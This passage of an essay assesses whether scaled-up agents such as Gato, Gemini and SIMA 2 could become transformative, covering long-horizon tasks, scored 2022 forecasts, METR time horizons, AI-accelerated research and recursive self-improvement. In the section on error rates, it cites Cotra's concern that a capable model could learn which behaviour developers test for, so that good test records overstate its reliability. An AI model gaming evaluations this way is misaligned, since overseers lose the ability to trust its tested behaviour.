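In a 2022 LessWrong discussion of Gato, one participant was certain that the system could not become dangerous or transformative just by training on more data, such as code and research papers. He argued that Gato contained many fragments of a world model but could not combine them to simulate what would happen and form a new long-term plan. Someone who wants to cure a disease and realises that a faster computer would help will try to get one. Gato might be able to write that a faster computer would help, but it would not try to get one unless the people or programs it copied had done so in a similar situation.

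This describes Gato well, but Alex differs on this point. Alex's RL stage rewards finished results, which favours actions that help later, and Alex also learns to predict what its actions will lead to. The objector himself thought researchers had plenty of promising techniques to add.

Later systems support him on both points. SIMA 2 needed more than copying, and Google's Minecraft agents pursued one goal through hundreds of deaths. GPT-6 Astra worked out the goals of games that came without instructions. Nobody has shown that these results depend on a single integrated world model, but the agents can evidently plan.

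### Few recordings of long projects

The same participant raised a harder problem about data. An agent needs examples of long-term work to learn it by imitation, and there are fewer examples of longer projects. For the longest projects, it would need records of people founding companies or religions that outlived them. He thought it would be more feasible to imitate AI researchers over weeks or months, but he doubted that enough of them would record their work in sufficient detail.

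Suppose 1,000 researchers let Magma record them for a year of 2,000 working hours each. The recordings would contain two million examples of one-hour tasks but only 4,000 examples of three-month projects. RL has the same difficulty, because an agent that attempts a three-month project is scored only after three months.

Cotra suggests that developers could break long episodes into shorter pieces. A three-month project takes about 500 hours, and an agent may already know how to do most of the individual tasks. But it lacks practice at choosing which tasks to do and at noticing in the second week that the project is failing. Silver and Sutton propose that the agent learn from signals it receives during the project, which helps if early signals predict the final result. In research they often don't, because a project can produce clean data every day while investigating the wrong question.

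The results from 2026 suggest the difficulty is real but depends on feedback. The Minecraft agents kept going for more than a day in a game where errors had immediate consequences. Most three-month projects are more like the office work in OSWorld 2.0, where errors often went unnoticed and agents finished none of the longest tasks.

### Winning games and doing useful work

An agent may become very good at games without being able to do anything that people would pay for. Silver and Sutton largely concede that this was true of past RL systems, which beat people at Go, chess, poker and StarCraft but did not progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. Training on human data supplied the breadth that those systems lacked, and Silver and Sutton expect the next agents to combine that breadth with the ability to discover things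 for themselves through RL.

DeepMind's own history is the best reply. Mint reports that the company's researchers moved from Breakout to Go and then to AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize in 2024. But AlphaFold can't play Breakout, and it didn't learn biology by playing games. The researchers applied their experience to new problems, which is different from a single network transferring its skill.

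Google co-founder Sergey Brin now sees more of the second kind of transfer. In Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI*, he says that general Gemini models increasingly match or beat specialised ones in mathematics and science, and that training on coding can improve mathematical reasoning and vice versa. But he says protein folding still needs its own model. His examples don't include games, and SIMA 2 got worse at mathematics and science when it learned to play them.

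This objection is therefore a reason to doubt that ever more game training will produce economic value. It is much weaker against Cotra's scenario, in which games are a small part of the training and Alex practises the work that Magma wants done.

### One error in a hundred

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, thought in 2022 that existing methods could in principle produce transformative AI with enough computing power, engineering and good data. But he expected it to arrive later than a forecast based on computing power suggested, because a system has to be extremely robust before anyone can deploy it, and removing all its faults takes a lot of work.

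As with collecting logs in Minecraft, small error rates matter a great deal over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 500 steps without an error in 0.7% of attempts. At 99.9%, it does so in 61%. An agent that stays at 99% but catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors improves by the same amount. The office agents did little to catch and repair their errors, so there is probably room to improve.

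Research can also tolerate more failure than most jobs. Magma could benefit from an agent that gets 99 out of 100 attempted proofs wrong, as long as a program can identify the correct one, but sending even one payment in 100 to the wrong account would be a serious problem. An unreliable agent could therefore speed up mathematics or chip design before anyone trusted it to handle payments. But Cotra points out that in policy, economics and parts of biology, decisive proof is rarely possible, and people have to judge weaker evidence. In those fields, checking Alex's work would take people about as long as checking each other's work does now.

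She expects ordinary training to remove most of the faults that developers can see, which would be enough to make a model commercially useful. She worries about the faults that remain, because a capable model could learn which behaviour developers test for. If so, a good test record would overstate how reliable Alex is outside the laboratory.

### Scoring the forecasts for "Gato II"

Forecasts from 2022 help show how well people understood where this research was going. After Hassabis said that DeepMind was scaling up Gato, people predicted the result in a LessWrong discussion, *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* (2022). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave probabilities for a system he called Gato II.

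DeepMind has not released a model by that name. A later comment in the discussion identifies Gemini as the scaled-up Gato, and SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini trained to act. The table compares Kokotajlo's forecasts against those two systems.

| Forecast for Gato II | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 billion parameters | 75% | Unknown, because Google doesn't publish Gemini's size |
| Context window two to four times as long as Gato's | Perhaps also 75% | Wrong: Gemini 2.5 Pro's is 1,024 times as long |
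| No significant new algorithms | 75% | Wrong: SIMA 2 reasons in text and learned partly by RL |
| A larger set of training tasks | 90% | Right, if Gemini's general training counts |
| On most tasks, better than the same network trained on that task alone | 70% | Unknown, because Google has published no such comparison |
| Larger gains from step-by-step reasoning than a language model of the same size | 60% | Unknown, for the same reason |
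| Still worse than people at Atari games it hasn't trained on | 90% | Probably right, judging by similar games |

The last result is based on GameWorld's browser games, where Gemini 3 Flash did much worse than a novice. Those aren't Atari games. Gemini may have seen some of them in training, but that should have helped it.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − x)², where p is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. On the three resolved forecasts with clear probabilities, Kokotajlo scores

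(0.75² + 0.10² + 0.10²) / 3 ≈ 0.19.

If his 75% also covered the context window, the score rises to 0.29, worse than guessing. Three or four forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, and he called the numbers rough guesses. But both his clear errors came from expecting a modest extension of the same design.

Another participant in the discussion predicted that within two years a Gato-like model would be able to operate a computer, solve some olympiad problems and learn new Atari games about as fast as people. He added that learning games this quickly would probably require RL. Computer use arrived roughly on time, at least as a prototype. AlphaProof solved olympiad problems, but it was a specialised system. The Atari forecast failed, since general models were still well behind a novice at simple browser games in 2026.

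### Ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger

In the earlier discussion of Gato's release, someone asked what the system could do if it were 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger and the amount and variety of its data grew by the same factor. The participant who had objected that Gato lacked goals was 95% sure that nobody would build the version 100 times larger and 99.9% sure that nobody would build the one 1,000 times larger, because developers would have to find another way of getting training data. If someone did build the largest version, he gave it a 50% chance of handling almost any problem no longer than the tasks it had trained on. The questioner's median estimate of the increase in scale needed to reach AGI was about 1,000 times.

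The first two forecasts have held up so far, and the reasoning behind them was sound. A Gato 100 times larger would have needed only about twice as much computing power as GPT-4, so computing power was not the obstacle. But nobody collected 100 times as many recordings from specialised agents. Google instead trained Gemini on general data, then used a comparatively small amount of gameplay to teach a version of it to act. Montti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that, by September 2026, the head of Google DeepMind was describing Gemini's shift from answering questions to getting things done.

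Shah made the most useful forecast in that discussion, although he put no number on it. He expected separate networks that use each other as tools to do better at the hardest tasks at first. As data and computing power grew, single networks would take over those tasks, and developers would move on to harder ones. According to Brin, Gemini has since absorbed work that once needed specialised models. Meanwhile, Gemini Pro gives SIMA 2 instructions for long tasks, and Gemini directs Genie's worlds.

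The 50% forecast bears most directly on whether scale is enough, but it will probably never be resolved. Someone would have to train a version of Gato 1,000 times larger without using most of what researchers have learned since 2022, and training it would cost more than any model has been reported to cost so far.

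## Other routes to the same capability

Nobody built the giant Gato, and in 2022 two researchers had doubted that such a network was the right approach. Rohin Shah expected separate networks to be more useful than a single one, at least for a while. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought scaling language models would not lead to human-level intelligence.

### One network or several

Shah's point was economic. A household robot might use separate networks for recognising objects, understanding requests and moving the arm. Each network has less to learn, and engineers can test or replace one without retraining the rest.

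He qualified this by saying that a single network takes over a task once it has enough data, size and computing power. Meta researchers led by Armen Aghajanyan found a crossover of this kind in 2023. Small networks trained on both speech and text did worse than separate networks trained on one or the other. The researchers used fitted curves to predict how large a network would have to be to benefit from the mixture, and a network of that size did. PaLM-E fits the same pattern, since its largest version lost far less of its language ability than its smallest.

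General models have since taken over much of the work in language, images and code that separate networks used to do. They still use many tools, but most are ordinary programs, such as a browser or a code editor. Agents that divide up work are often copies of the same model. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Shah's choice between one network and several specialists did not include copies of one model sharing the work. Specialist networks are still used where the data is unusual, as in protein folding, or where a robot has to react quickly. On the whole, Shah's qualification has proved more accurate than the view it qualified.

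### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

AI might be transformative without video or robot bodies. Cotra's imagined scientist, Alex, worked entirely at a computer, and today's models are best at software work. If agents could automate AI research, they might solve the problems of video and robotics themselves.

The best-known measure of progress in that direction comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a logistic curve that can be written as

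p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of 30 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of eight hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. It also isn't the time an agent can work unattended, though people often misread it that way.

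The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. An experienced employee might need far less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

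By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a press report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

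The update also tested the models on work that needs judgement, and they did poorly. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year of exponential growth on checkable tasks may therefore be weak evidence of progress in choosing what to research.

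### Two hours at the office

OpenAI's internal figures look less dramatic. *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
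|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, because two points can't test the shape of a curve and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. But it helps assess Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work at OpenAI and Google lags far behind METR's trend and that the gap is growing. He is right that it lags far behind, since two hours is much shorter than a working week. However, the implied 50% length doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. Naam compares growth rates at 80%, where there was almost no progress. The agents seem to be completing more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on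 short ones. Researchers may also have given them harder work as they improved, which would hide some progress.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Programmers can test such code, so ease of checking can't fully explain the gap. People still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

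### Anthropic's doubled pace

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company went from copying snippets of code out of chatbots to having agents write whole files. According to company figures reported in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code in 2026, and each person produced eight times as much code as before. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because a model can write ten times as much code for the same experiment.

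METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for an effect on the models themselves, drawing on 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

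This is the best outside evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. METR also points out that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

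Employees believe the effect is much larger. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. If the employees' estimate were true and the company still moved only twice as fast, about 45% of the research process would have to be running at its old speed.

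AI mostly assists people rather than doing research independently. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Even so, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

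### When would the feedback sustain itself?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Doubled progress doesn't imply this, because Anthropic was still adding chips while its models improved. It is unclear whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips.

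Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how little computing power a given capability takes, and C the capability of the models. Acceleration sustains itself if

(effect of A on new discoveries) + (effect of C on new discoveries) × (effect of A on C) > 1.

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first effect is usually well below 1, because the easy discoveries are made first. Suppose it is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%. The total is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so growth slows down unless the company adds people or chips. If models become more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds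 up even without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with data from Epoch AI's capabilities index. They calculate that each additional point must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback to sustain itself, and estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At Epoch's rate of 14 points a year, 9% compounds to a factor of 3.3 a year and 15% to a factor of 7.1. On this estimate, the feedback was far from self-sustaining in September 2026, but it was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

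*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, in response to researchers who say that agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. One example of AI R&D is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its participants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, though most of their work went into ideas that failed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, starting from an already optimised version, contributed only a little.

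Agents may also improve only some parts of the process. If training has two stages that use equal computing power and agents eliminate the computing power needed for one, training becomes twice as efficient but improves no further. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy pays for. Progress in narrow capabilities could reinforce itself without much changing the broad ones, producing extraordinary coding agents that still couldn't design a useful evaluation.

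### Experiments and physical work

Even an AI researcher with excellent ideas has to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Ten times as many automated researchers would compete for the same chips, and making more chips takes factories, power stations and time. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis.

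The limit is more obvious outside AI research. Under Karnofsky's test, AI is transformative if it can do either the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or those that earned over half of all wages. An agent without a body would be more likely to meet the wage criterion, because office work pays well, while many people grow food, build houses, drive, clean or look after others. If that physical work accounts for half the cost of what an economy produces and nothing can replace it, making everything else free would at most double output. That would be a huge change, but the industrial revolution eventually multiplied output per person by much more.

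Software and research could be enough for transformation through scientific discovery, particularly if the discoveries include better robots. But someone would still have to build those robots and test them on real objects such as eggs and shirts.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun thinks a system that mainly predicts text will not get that far. One of his arguments is that a four-year-old has taken in roughly as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text used to train a very large language model. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, that comes to about 115 trillion bytes. But children born blind also become intelligent, and much of what the eye takes in is repetition, so bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn.

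His other argument is about planning. A language model commits itself to one token after another, whereas a person can imagine what an action will lead to and reject it. The design that LeCun proposed in 2022 makes this the central step. A perception module turns what the agent sees into an abstract state s, a world model P predicts the next state, and a cost module C rates how bad each state is. An actor module then searches for the actions a_1, …, a_T that minimise

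C(s_1) + C(s_2) + … + C(s_T), where s_(t+1) = P(s_t, a_t, z_t).

Here z stands for whatever the agent can't know, such as which way a pedestrian will turn. Part of the cost is built in, as pain and hunger are in animals, and part is learned. The design also has a short-term memory and a module that sets up the others for the current task. A practised plan can become a reflex, so the agent doesn't have to search every time.

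As in V-JEPA 2, the world model predicts abstract states instead of pixels. When it is trained together with the perception module, the perception module can output the same numbers for every scene, which makes the predictions perfect but useless. The training has to prevent this, for instance by requiring the numbers to vary from scene to scene.

For long tasks, LeCun proposes planning at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top level would plan to reach the airport and catch a flight, a lower one would plan to find a taxi, and the lowest would plan the movements for standing up from a chair. This is the least developed part of the proposal. V-JEPA 2, which follows his design at a single level, needed people to supply pictures of the intermediate steps for picking up and placing a cup.

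LeCun's view would gain strong support if an agent built this way found its own intermediate steps and then beat a language-model agent that had learned from the same recordings. It would lose support if language-model agents kept mastering unfamiliar tasks without such a planner. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of this second kind, because nobody told it the rules or the goals. LeCun's supporters can reply that those games have a few discrete moves and fixed rules, which are easy to put into words, and that general models still did badly at Breakout. That reply is fair for now, but it will be less convincing if the next models play Breakout well.

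### Brooks and the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that robots will learn to use their hands skillfully from either language or video. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that companies training humanoid robots on videos of people are leaving out the most important data, which is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, around 1,000 in each fingertip. He points to experiments by the physiologist Roland Johansson, in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match, although her eyes and muscles worked normally.

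Brooks also thinks people draw the wrong lesson from earlier successes. Engineers had spent decades working out how to record and compress sound and pictures to suit human senses before networks learned to recognise speech and images from huge datasets, but nobody has a comparable way of recording touch.

Robot-learning researchers have answered mainly with demonstrations. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block in its fingers without touch sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots make espresso and fold shirts using cameras and the positions of their joints. A wrist camera can show a shirt stretching or a cup starting to slip, and a robot can learn through RL which grip works without measuring force. The method could also use touch, since Gato already turned the forces in a robot's joints into tokens.

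These replies show that robots can do more without touch than Brooks's argument suggests. They don't show that robots can do everything that way, because the developers chose the tasks and most of the robots have simple two-fingered grippers. Kareer and colleagues had trouble judging a person's grip from video, which supports Brooks on the narrower point that video leaves out something robots need. A direct test would be to train the same policy with and without touch sensors on tasks such as lighting a match or threading a needle, and see whether more video closes the performance gap.
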